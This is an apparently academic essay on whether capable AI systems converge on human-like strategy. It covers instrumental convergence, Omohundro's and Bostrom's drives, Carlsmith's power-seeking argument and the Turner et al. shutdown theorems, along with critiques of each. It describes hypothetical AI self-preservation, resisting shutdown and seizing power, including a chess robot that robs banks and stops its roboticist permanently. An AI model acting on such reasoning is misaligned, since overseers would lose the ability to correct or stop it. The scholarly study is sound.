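# Whether Capable AI Systems Converge on Human-Like Strategic Reasoning

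## The question, and three things convergence could mean

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, such as improving themselves, unless their designers counteracted them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the claim its name and its best-known wording, and its examples include self-preservation and acquiring resources. The claim matters to AI safety because such instrumental goals could set a system against people even if nobody had given it a hostile final goal.

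Philosophers have since disputed how much of the claim is true. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in it but suspects that it has limited use for prediction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its leading defences do not establish a version strong enough to support forecasts of catastrophe. The dispute is part of a broader question about strategic reasoning, which means choosing actions by working out their later consequences, including how other agents will respond. Would a highly capable AI system arrive at the strategies a human strategist would, even if its goals were nothing like ours?

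### One task, two strategists

Bostrom's example is a superintelligent system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources, since more computers could calculate more digits, and to eliminate threats to itself, since it could not keep calculating if someone switched it off.

People have taken on the same task, so the human side of the comparison is documented. Emma Haruka Iwao led two record calculations of pi at Google. *Pi in the sky* (Iwao, 2019) explains that the time and resources needed grow faster than the number of digits, and that a hardware failure becomes harder to survive as the run goes on. *Even more pi in the sky* (Iwao, 2022) describes the later record of 100 trillion digits. Her team joined one computing machine to 32 storage machines and tried dozens of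 configurations, ending with a design about twice as fast as the first. They scheduled a backup every two days and wrote a script for restarting from a backup, which they never needed during the 158-day run. Another team's calculation of 300 trillion digits took 225 days. Yee, who wrote the software that all these teams used, attributes about 50 of those days to downtime, mostly from outside causes such as power outages and unreliable air conditioning (Yee, 2025, *News (2025)*).

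So a human strategist does secure more computers and guard against interruption, but only up to a point. In 2025 the hardware publication StorageReview computed 314 trillion digits of pi, a record confirmed by Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). Its team used a single server, whereas the previous record-holder had used a storage cluster. To gain speed and save electricity, the team left the 34 drives holding the working data without redundancy and protected only the drives that stored the finished digits. The team stopped after 110 days, once it had the record.

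The human teams cared about digits, but also about money, power bills and beating the last record. Bostrom's system has no such competing concerns. It would plausibly begin as they did, by acquiring machines and keeping them running. Whether it would go much further depends on what its goal rewards and how far ahead it plans, and both need to be defined precisely.

### Goals, gambles and horizons

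The terms come from decision theory and reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system acts and learns from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the system may face. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and researchers use it to represent a goal or train a system. The pi system's reward function might assign one point per correct digit. The standard aim in reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as an instance of maximising expected utility.

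The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this as EU(A) = Σ P_A(o)·U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the act with the highest expected utility.

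Suppose the pi system must choose between two runs. An unprotected run has an 80% chance of yielding 300 trillion digits and otherwise yields nothing. A protected run, with frequent backups, is slower but has a 95% chance of yielding 250 trillion digits and otherwise yields nothing. If each trillion digits is worth one unit of utility, the unprotected run scores 0.80 × 300 = 240 and the protected run scores 0.95 × 250 = 237.5, so the maximiser skips the backups. Now suppose the goal is instead to pass 200 trillion digits, worth 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The unprotected run scores 0.80 and the protected run scores 0.95, so the maximiser makes the backups. The machines, the odds and the planner's skill are the same in both versions.

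Two agents who rank all outcomes in the same order can still choose differently. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain and would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, the walker should take the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 5 against 4 for leaving it at home. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the walker should leave it, by 4.4 to 4. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though its companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), lists four standing challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

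The discount factor, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. The system adds up r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

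A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences. Discounting reduces the value of later rewards gradually, with no sharp cutoff, so *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies demonstration software for reinforcement learning, uses an "effective horizon", the distance within which some chosen share of the available return lies. If that share is 90% and each step is a day with the same reward on offer, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 230 days, and a factor of 0.9 gives about 22. Suppose two systems with these discount factors both have computing pi as their final goal, and a calculation yields its reward only on day 110. The system with the 0.99 factor values that reward at a third of its full value, and the other values it at about one part in a hundred thousand. Although they share a final goal, only the system with the longer horizon has much reason to protect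 a server for four months.

### Subgoals, moves and reasoning

Saying that AI systems "converge" on human strategy can mean that they adopt the same instrumental goals as humans, make the same moves in a given situation, or choose by the same inner reasoning process. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Bostrom claims only that agents would converge on subgoals. He adds that a superintelligence's specific actions would remain hard to predict, since it might pursue familiar subgoals through plans that would not occur to us. People with the same subgoals already choose different plans. Iwao's team and StorageReview both wanted ample storage and a run that would finish, but Iwao's team built a cluster and copied the working data every two days, while StorageReview bought denser drives and made no copies. An agent may also never pursue something that would be useful to it, so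 Thorstad separates three claims: that certain things would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that agents would pursue them to a catastrophic degree.

Chess players can choose the same move through different reasoning. A conventional chess engine may examine millions of positions and compare numerical scores, while a grandmaster considers a handful of candidate moves that experience brings to mind, and both may choose the same move. Economists have long relied on a similar distinction between predicting choices and explaining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory can predict what people choose without accurately modeling the psychology behind the choice. Players can also make the same move with different subgoals. Two players may agree to exchange queens, one because she wants a safe draw and the other because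 he expects to win the endgame.

The two pi systems above show the reverse case. They reason identically, multiplying and adding the same probabilities, but make opposite moves because their utilities differ. Gallow extends the point to subgoals in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own intellect would only delay the delivery, so better reasoning makes the agent less likely to do either.

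Evidence for one kind of convergence is therefore weak evidence for the others. A record of games is evidence about a system's moves, while an experiment in which a model resists shutdown is evidence about its subgoals. The experiment does not show whether anything like human deliberation produced the resistance.

### Where a resemblance might come from

An AI system might seem to behave like a human strategist for any of three reasons. The situation may reward that behaviour, so that any competent planner would find it. The system may have learned it from human text. Or the observer may be seeing human-like reasoning that isn't there. The three explanations often fit a single observation equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

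*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains a machine's behaviour purely by its situation. A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. This reasoning doesn't depend on human nature. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should change when the payoffs change. Suppose one computer is calculating pi and a second is ready to resume from the last digit, with nothing lost. There is then no reason to guard the first computer. Bostrom makes the related point that software agents able to copy themselves need not place much value on any particular body or copy. Omohundro's explanation also implies that replacing the system with one of a quite different design should change its behaviour little, as long as the new system has the same goal and plans equally well.

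If models learn strategic behaviour from human text, we should expect almost the opposite pattern. A language model learns by predicting text, mostly written by people and full of characters who try to stay alive and gather allies. A model that had picked up self-protection in this way might protect itself even when it gained nothing, and might stop when a prompt gave it another role. Different training text should change its behaviour even if the payoffs stayed the same. Bostrom listed *inheritance* as one of three routes to predicting a superintelligence, but he had in mind a digital copy of a particular human brain, and training on text copies people much less closely. Some of what language models do fits this explanation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that their answers to different prompts may seem to imply inconsistent values. That would be odd in an agent with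 one fixed final goal, though it does not settle where any particular strategy came from.

The third explanation is that the resemblance exists only in the description. People say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate (Bostrom's example), but nobody predicts the machine's behaviour on that basis. Iwao's backup script is a closer case. One could call it protective because it saves the calculation every two days. A strategist guarding the calculation would make the next backup early on hearing that a storm threatened the power supply, but the script would not, because it checks only how long ago the last backup was. A resemblance that exists only in the description fails in this way as soon as circumstances change.

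More than one of these explanations can be true at once. People wrote a lot about protecting what they need, partly because their own situations rewarded it. A language model may therefore have learned from text a strategy that its situation also rewards. A single episode is not enough to separate the effect of the training text from the effect of the rewards. An experimenter has to vary the payoffs while keeping the wording and the system fixed, and then vary the wording or the training.

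### Unfamiliar ends, familiar means

Bostrom begins the classic argument for instrumental convergence by warning against expecting machines to resemble us. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds, and suggests that an AI's motives could be less human than an alien's. Evolution would at least have given the alien some concern with food, injury or offspring, while an AI need not care about any of these for its own sake. He thinks a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

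Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This narrow definition answers the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting digits is a pointless way to spend eternity. He allows that a fully *rational* being might see this, but a system could lack that insight and still plan superbly. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may still plan faultlessly despite his bizarre preferences.

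The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and it allows minor exceptions (a mind that urgently wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long). Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *arguing orthogonality published form*. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He also argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. None of this shows which goals are likely. A system trained for a task may well be more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have a random goal, a concern that Gallow calls fair but sets aside for the sake of argument.

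The orthogonality thesis fits awkwardly with the prediction that a superintelligence would pursue its goals by familiar means. As Gallow observes, Bostrom urges humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. We are supposed to assume nothing about its goals, yet expect it to protect itself and accumulate resources, much as an ambitious person might.

These claims do not strictly contradict each other. Bostrom lets the ends vary and holds planning skill fixed, so any familiarity in the means must come from facts about the world, such as a computer being useful for calculating pi and for many other goals. But the thesis also makes the means harder to predict, because whether a means is worth taking depends on its costs as well as its benefits, and a cost, as Gallow points out, is simply something the agent does not want. If we know nothing about a system's final goal, we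 don't know what it would count as a cost either. Predicting means from unknown ends therefore requires some reason to think that, across a wide range of goals, the benefits of survival and resources usually outweigh whatever the agent must give up for them.

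## The argument that different goals lead to the same means

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro argued that a goal-seeking system gains from improving and protecting itself, and he called the resulting tendencies "drives". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

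His argument starts with self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient will perform better from then on, but a change that accidentally altered its goals would do damage for just as long. The system therefore has reason to study its own workings before changing them, and to state its goals explicitly so that later versions keep to them.

For the next step, Omohundro appeals to a theorem from economics that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else others can exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could pay for one trip after another and end up where it started. He argues that competitors and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting, while a system that can rewrite itself would look for all of its weaknesses and so move towards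 maximising expected utility. Such a system would protect its utility function, because future versions that maximised something else would do worse by its present standards. It would also resist being switched off and want more space, time, matter and free energy, which help with almost any goal.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot would resist anyone who wanted it to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. It would store its data redundantly, put copies of itself in different places, and raise money for chess books and tutors, by robbing banks if necessary. If it expected a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it would want to stop him permanently. None of this requires malice, because the robot's utility function counts chess games and gives no negative weight to murder.

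Omohundro allows exceptions, even to the tendency of systems to protect their goals. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. An agent in a conflict might change its utility function to value revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and let its rival see the change to deter an attack. Keeping final goals is therefore only a means of achieving them, and an agent can have reason to change them.

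### Bostrom's list of five

The first of the five instrumental goals Bostrom lists is self-preservation. A system whose goal extends into the future can usually do something for that goal as long as it is still around, so it can have reason to survive without valuing survival for its own sake. He argues similarly for preserving final goals, because an agent that still has its present goal next year will still be working towards it. He thinks that for software that can copy itself, preserving its goals matters more than the survival of any one copy. An agent might still adopt a new final goal, such as honouring its commitments, if others would then trust it enough to make a deal.

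His third item is cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning generally leads to better decisions. He is more cautious here than Omohundro. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a bookmaker who exploits them, but an agent that never bets, or expects to meet no such bookmaker, loses little by leaving them alone. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Omohundro did say that a system would remove its irrationalities only if this did not take too many resources, but Bostrom's examples suggest that this condition will often not be met.

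Better technology, such as faster code or cheaper construction methods, is useful because it lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs. But it also takes resources to obtain the technology, learn it and fit it in with what the agent already has. Which technology counts as better depends on the agent's goals. Bostrom points out that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have had good reasons, given their own interests.

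The last item is resources, where Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead to unlimited acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose, and a system would need to build only one self-replicating space probe to start colonising much of the universe. In one example, a system's goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but an expected-utility maximiser would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

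The example works only if checking doesn't reduce anything the system values. Suppose success is worth 1, the chance of an unnoticed mistake starts at 1%, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth. The first check is then worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If each check also uses up resources worth 0.0005, the system stops after two. Bostrom states this condition and adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways of gathering resources or have equally powerful competitors.

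### The argument in six lines

One can set out the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom share as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has final goals about the state of the world.
2. It models the consequences of its actions, including what would follow if it gained resources or if someone switched it off.
3. It chooses means by how well they serve its goals.
4. Certain means, such as survival and resources, serve most final goals.
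5. For most of those goals, the benefits of these means outweigh their costs.
6. So the system will probably pursue them.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the system, and people could build a system that fails any of them. Omohundro describes a hypothetical chess robot that fails premise 1. It keeps its number of wins in an internal register, and its utility function rewards a high number in that register rather than actual wins, so it can stop playing chess and increase the number. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, fails premise 2. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts it as a planner but notes that its models cover only the Go board. AlphaGo cannot guard its power supply to win, because its models do not represent one.

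Premise 4 is mainly a claim about the world, since a computer needs electricity whatever it is calculating. But the word "most" requires a way of counting possible goals, which facts about electricity don't provide. Premise 5 is about both the world and the system. The world determines how much electricity there is and who is guarding it, while the system's goals determine how strongly they count against taking it from those guards.

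### From useful to pursued

In Bostrom's official wording of the thesis, certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. That inference skips premise 5. Gallow objects that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might well fail anyway. He therefore distinguishes the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. He warns that when people say an AI "will be incentivised" to gather resources, they often argue that resources would be valuable to it and then conclude that it will pursue them.

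The same gap can go unnoticed when "power" is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, which makes power valuable by definition. As Gallow remarks, cost-free birthday candles are valuable in the same sense, but nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them.

Thorstad uses "Goal Realization" for the claim that some things are useful for many goals, and "Goal Pursuit" for the claim that many agents would pursue those things. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

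Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that agents would pursue these things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc makes a similar point with the example of a father who needs some power to care for his children but wouldn't necessarily benefit from ever more of it. He argues that predicting disaster requires a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is the system's best way of achieving everything it cares about, even if this destroys humanity.

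These examples involve people, who have many competing concerns. They are less persuasive when applied to a machine whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi and which has no scruples to outweigh the money. Gallow's point about the drawbacks of gathering resources still applies, since a system with a single goal can waste time that way, as his milk-fetching agent would. But the point is much less reassuring if the goal has no deadline.

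### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith made the most careful case for the argument in a 2021 report written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He considers only systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They engage in agentic planning, meaning that they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that those models capture reasonably accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. A strategically aware planner could predict the effects of having more computing power about as well as a person could, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

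These conditions make premises 1 to 3 more precise and assume less than Omohundro did. Carlsmith does not require the system to maximise expected utility, to have simple or constant objectives, or to be able to modify itself. But he excludes a language model that writes an excellent business plan only because a prompt asked for one, since it isn't choosing its output to promote an objective of its own.

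His central hypothesis is that such agents will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and maintain power, because power will help them pursue their objectives. By "power" he means, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. This definition makes Goal Realization almost automatically true, so the argument depends mainly on whether the benefits of seeking power outweigh the drawbacks.

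The hypothesis belongs to a six-step argument about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power, collectively causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
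5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021 and raised it above 10% in May 2022.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some earlier work. It is not enough, he writes, that an AI has *some* incentive to seek power. One has to compare its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how bad failure would be. For an expected-utility maximiser, seizing power is worthwhile only if

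pA + (1 − p)F − I > S

where p is the chance of success, A the value of the power gained, F the value of failing, I the cost of doing things that it dislikes, and S the value of the best alternative.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of success, and would then have to live on the run. Suppose she values keeping her job at 10, the money and life on the run at 30, and failure at −40, and subtracts 5 for having to lie and steal. The theft scores 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−40) − 5 = −10, so she stays in her job. If success were certain, the theft would score 25 and she would steal. But if she subtracted 25 instead of 5 for the lying and stealing, it would score only 5, and she would stay even with no risk of failure, though she wants the money equally in all three cases.

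The essay adds a condition about time, because an AI that must finish a coding task within ten minutes may have no time to break into other computers, however useful they would be. Carlsmith thinks that AI developers are already heading towards systems that meet, or nearly meet, his conditions on planning and goals. He is much less sure that seizing power would be worthwhile for such systems, even if they were superintelligent.

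### From misaligned goals to catastrophe

A common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit starts from misalignment, meaning that a system has goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. According to this argument, humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and misaligned agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to take over the world for that reason. The argument works only if the systems care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so strongly that achievable amounts of it would, for them, outweigh that harm.

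The usual evidence comes from training that went wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that more advanced systems may have such faults to some degree, but he notes that many of the examples depend on very simple systems and that none comes close to the misalignment the argument requires. He expects a system trained on vast amounts of human text to understand what people mean. To illustrate this, he gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours for its medical trials. The model rejected the plan because it would cause unnecessary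 harm.

That conversation is evidence that the model can explain what is wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it could carry the plan out, since a system may understand human values without sharing them. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by saying so. Still, a defender of the argument needs more than the example of a key-collecting agent to show that catastrophic misalignment is likely.

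A defender can answer that the bar in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is higher than the argument needs to meet. The paper concerns a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power and that the effects add up. He also counts a system as safe only if it avoids unintended power-seeking on every input it meets in use, so one that behaves well almost all the time can still fail. This answer makes the forecast depend less on convergence and more on how many such systems people deploy and how well they can contain the failures.

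Carlsmith's 2025 essay suggests another reply. Suppose an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing. It would then only have to prefer the result to its best alternative, which requires only a weak form of instrumental convergence. This reply covers an AI that objects to certain ways of gaining power, such as lying, but not one that objects to people losing control, since every route leads to that. Carlsmith also thinks that humanity should try to avoid giving any single system such an advantage, and may well succeed.

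Thorstad says that informal arguments like the one from misalignment have not persuaded sceptics, so some theorists have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power.

### Neither fear nor ambition

The argument does not require a machine to fear death or hunger for power. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull that a person's willpower might resist. He observes that people do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, yet people with very different aims do it because trouble with the tax authorities would get in the way of most of those aims. A system could protect its server for the same kind of reason. When Omohundro compares his chess robot to a paranoid human sociopath, he is describing its behaviour, which he explains only in terms of playing chess. In a separate dispute, critics have asked whether the argument relies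 on human psychology in some less obvious way.

The argument also leaves open how the system reasons. Carlsmith models agentic planning on what humans do, such as working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it, but he places no specific constraints on the algorithm. A machine might search through possible sequences of actions, work backwards from a desired result, or do something with no human counterpart, as long as treating it as a planner gives accurate predictions. He contrasts planning with reflexes such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, but admits that the line blurs quickly because all complex thought consists of many much simpler steps.

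## What the theorems about options and shutdown prove

Claiming that certain means serve *most* final goals requires a way of counting goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and used it to prove theorems. They wanted to settle whether the prediction that AI systems will seek power comes from reading human instincts into machines or from the structure of the situations machines face. Most later work of this kind builds on their paper, which was published in its final form in 2021.

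### A robot at a junction

Turner and colleagues represent a situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the chosen action. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, discounted by a factor of γ for each step of delay, and an optimal policy achieves the highest expected total. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and probabilities fixed and vary the rewards to study what optimal behaviour looks like across many goals.

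Suppose a robot at a junction can either switch itself off or enter a corridor that leads to a workshop, a library and a greenhouse. If it enters the corridor, it must pick one of these rooms, and the door then locks behind it for good. The robot therefore ends in one of four states (off, workshop, library or greenhouse) and collects that state's reward at every step from then on. Suppose also that the robot is patient, with a discount factor γ so close to 1 that only the reward of its final state matters.

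There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states, and "off" has the highest reward in six of them. If all 24 are equally likely, staying on is optimal in three cases out of four. The robot doesn't need to value survival for this to be true. The calculation treats "off" exactly like each of the rooms, and avoiding the greenhouse is also optimal in three cases out of four. Staying on is optimal more often than switching off because a robot in the corridor can still choose among three final states.

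The result also depends on how much weight the robot gives future rewards. With γ = 0, the robot would compare only the two states it can reach next, "off" and the corridor, and each would have the higher reward in half of the cases.

### How the formula measures power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, their measure is

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

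R is a reward function, and D is a probability distribution over reward functions, so it gives the likelihood of each goal. V*_R(s, γ) is the expected total discounted reward that the agent collects from s onwards if it follows the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over all the goals in D. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If an agent receives 0.6 at every later step, those rewards add up to 0.6γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives 0.6 again, so power is on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

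Suppose that under D, each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the "off" state the robot gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. From the corridor it can go to the best of three rooms, whose reward averages 3/4. The robot therefore gains more power by entering the corridor than by switching itself off.

The formula assumes that the agent can find the best policy, which sometimes gives odd results. For example, it implies that you have the power to win the lottery, because there is a policy under which you choose the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best possible one.

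Power also depends on D, the distribution over goals. If D contained only a goal that rewards being off, no other state would have more power than "off". A general claim about power therefore needs either a reason to favour one distribution or a result that holds across many.

### Counting by permutation

Turner and colleagues look for results that hold across many distributions. They take a reward function, swap its numbers among the states in every possible way, and call the resulting collection the function's orbit. The 24 assignments in the robot's case form one orbit, if we leave out the junction and the corridor. They say a statement holds for "most" reward functions if every orbit has at least as many members that make it true as make its opposite true. They treat distributions over reward functions in the same way.

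The proofs rely on swapping rewards. If "off" has the highest reward in an assignment, exchanging its reward with the workshop's gives the workshop the highest reward, so staying on becomes optimal. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so staying on must be optimal for at least as many assignments as switching off.

The first result is that states with more options have more power. Each policy has a tally of how often it would visit each state, with later visits given less weight. The corridor offers at least as many options as "off" if some relabeling of the states turns every tally available from "off" into one available from the corridor. The corridor then has at least as much power as "off" for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor.

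They also prove that preserving options tends to be optimal. Suppose everything the robot could do after switching off has a relabelled copy among the things it could do after entering the corridor, and it can reach those states only by making one of these two choices at the junction. Then entering the corridor is optimal for at least as many permutations as switching off.

Few environments are symmetrical enough to meet these conditions exactly, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore add a result for agents that, like the patient robot, maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular final state when others are available. In Pac-Man, moving towards a nearby ghost leads only to a "game over" screen, while moving away leaves thousands of other endings within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions,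 even though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring system.

Optimal agents do not seek power by definition, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. One road leads to three possible final states and has a power of 3/4. A second leads to only two of those three and has a power of 2/3. The second road is still optimal two-thirds of the time, because the first is a detour unless the agent prefers the state that only the first road reaches.

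The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. The forecast of catastrophe requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, whereas a theorem about shutdown supports a later step in the argument, that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being stopped. Turner and colleagues do, however, conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

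One could try to fill the gap by arguing that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and must stop people from using those resources to limit those options. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people might itself remove options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that values options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The fact that the theorems are about power doesn't fill the gap either, because an agent has power in this sense when it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

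An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2015), models resources directly. It describes a world with a finite number of regions, in which an agent's resources limit what it can do. An agent that does not care what happens in a region still has reason to take resources from it if they are worth more than the resources used to extract them. The model assumes that the agent is indifferent to some regions, but does not show that a trained system would be indifferent to the regions where people live.

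Thorstad's objection is a good reason not to treat the theorems as forecasts of catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that agents with different goals would converge on self-preservation, because avoiding shutdown is a form of self-preservation. That claim depends more on whether the counting is sound.

### Dreamland

To test the counting, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and in each of them it does something harmless inside its own computer, such as counting sheep.

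Suppose the robot's Dreamland has six states, and the robot can settle in any of them. Together with the three rooms, that makes nine possible final states. If every ordering of their rewards is equally likely, entering Dreamland is optimal two-thirds of the time, because six of the nine states are there. Entering would also increase the robot's power. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, as before, its power is 6/7 in Dreamland, compared with 3/4 in the corridor, even though all it can do in Dreamland is choose among those six states.

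Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because developers can teach their systems about Dreamland and make it as large as they like. With a million states in Dreamland and three rooms outside, the robot would stay out in only about three cases in a million.

They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the style of argument that produced the original result. If replacing one shutdown state with six makes no real difference to an agent, we can infer little about whether the agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that there was originally only one such state.

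If the six dream states count as one outcome, staying on is again optimal in three cases out of four. But someone could equally group the workshop, library and greenhouse into one outcome called "on", which would make the odds even. A defender can answer that different things happen in the three rooms, and that goals about the outside world will distinguish between the rooms but not between the dream states. That is plausible for many goals people might give a robot, but it is an assumption about what those goals concern, and it does not follow from the permutations.

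### Could the goals easily have been different?

Thorstad's other objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to divide up the outcomes. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He thinks the most natural way to connect the permutations to how agents will act is through luck. If most permutations of an agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, then an agent that accepts shutdown seems lucky, and we should expect many similar agents to avoid it.

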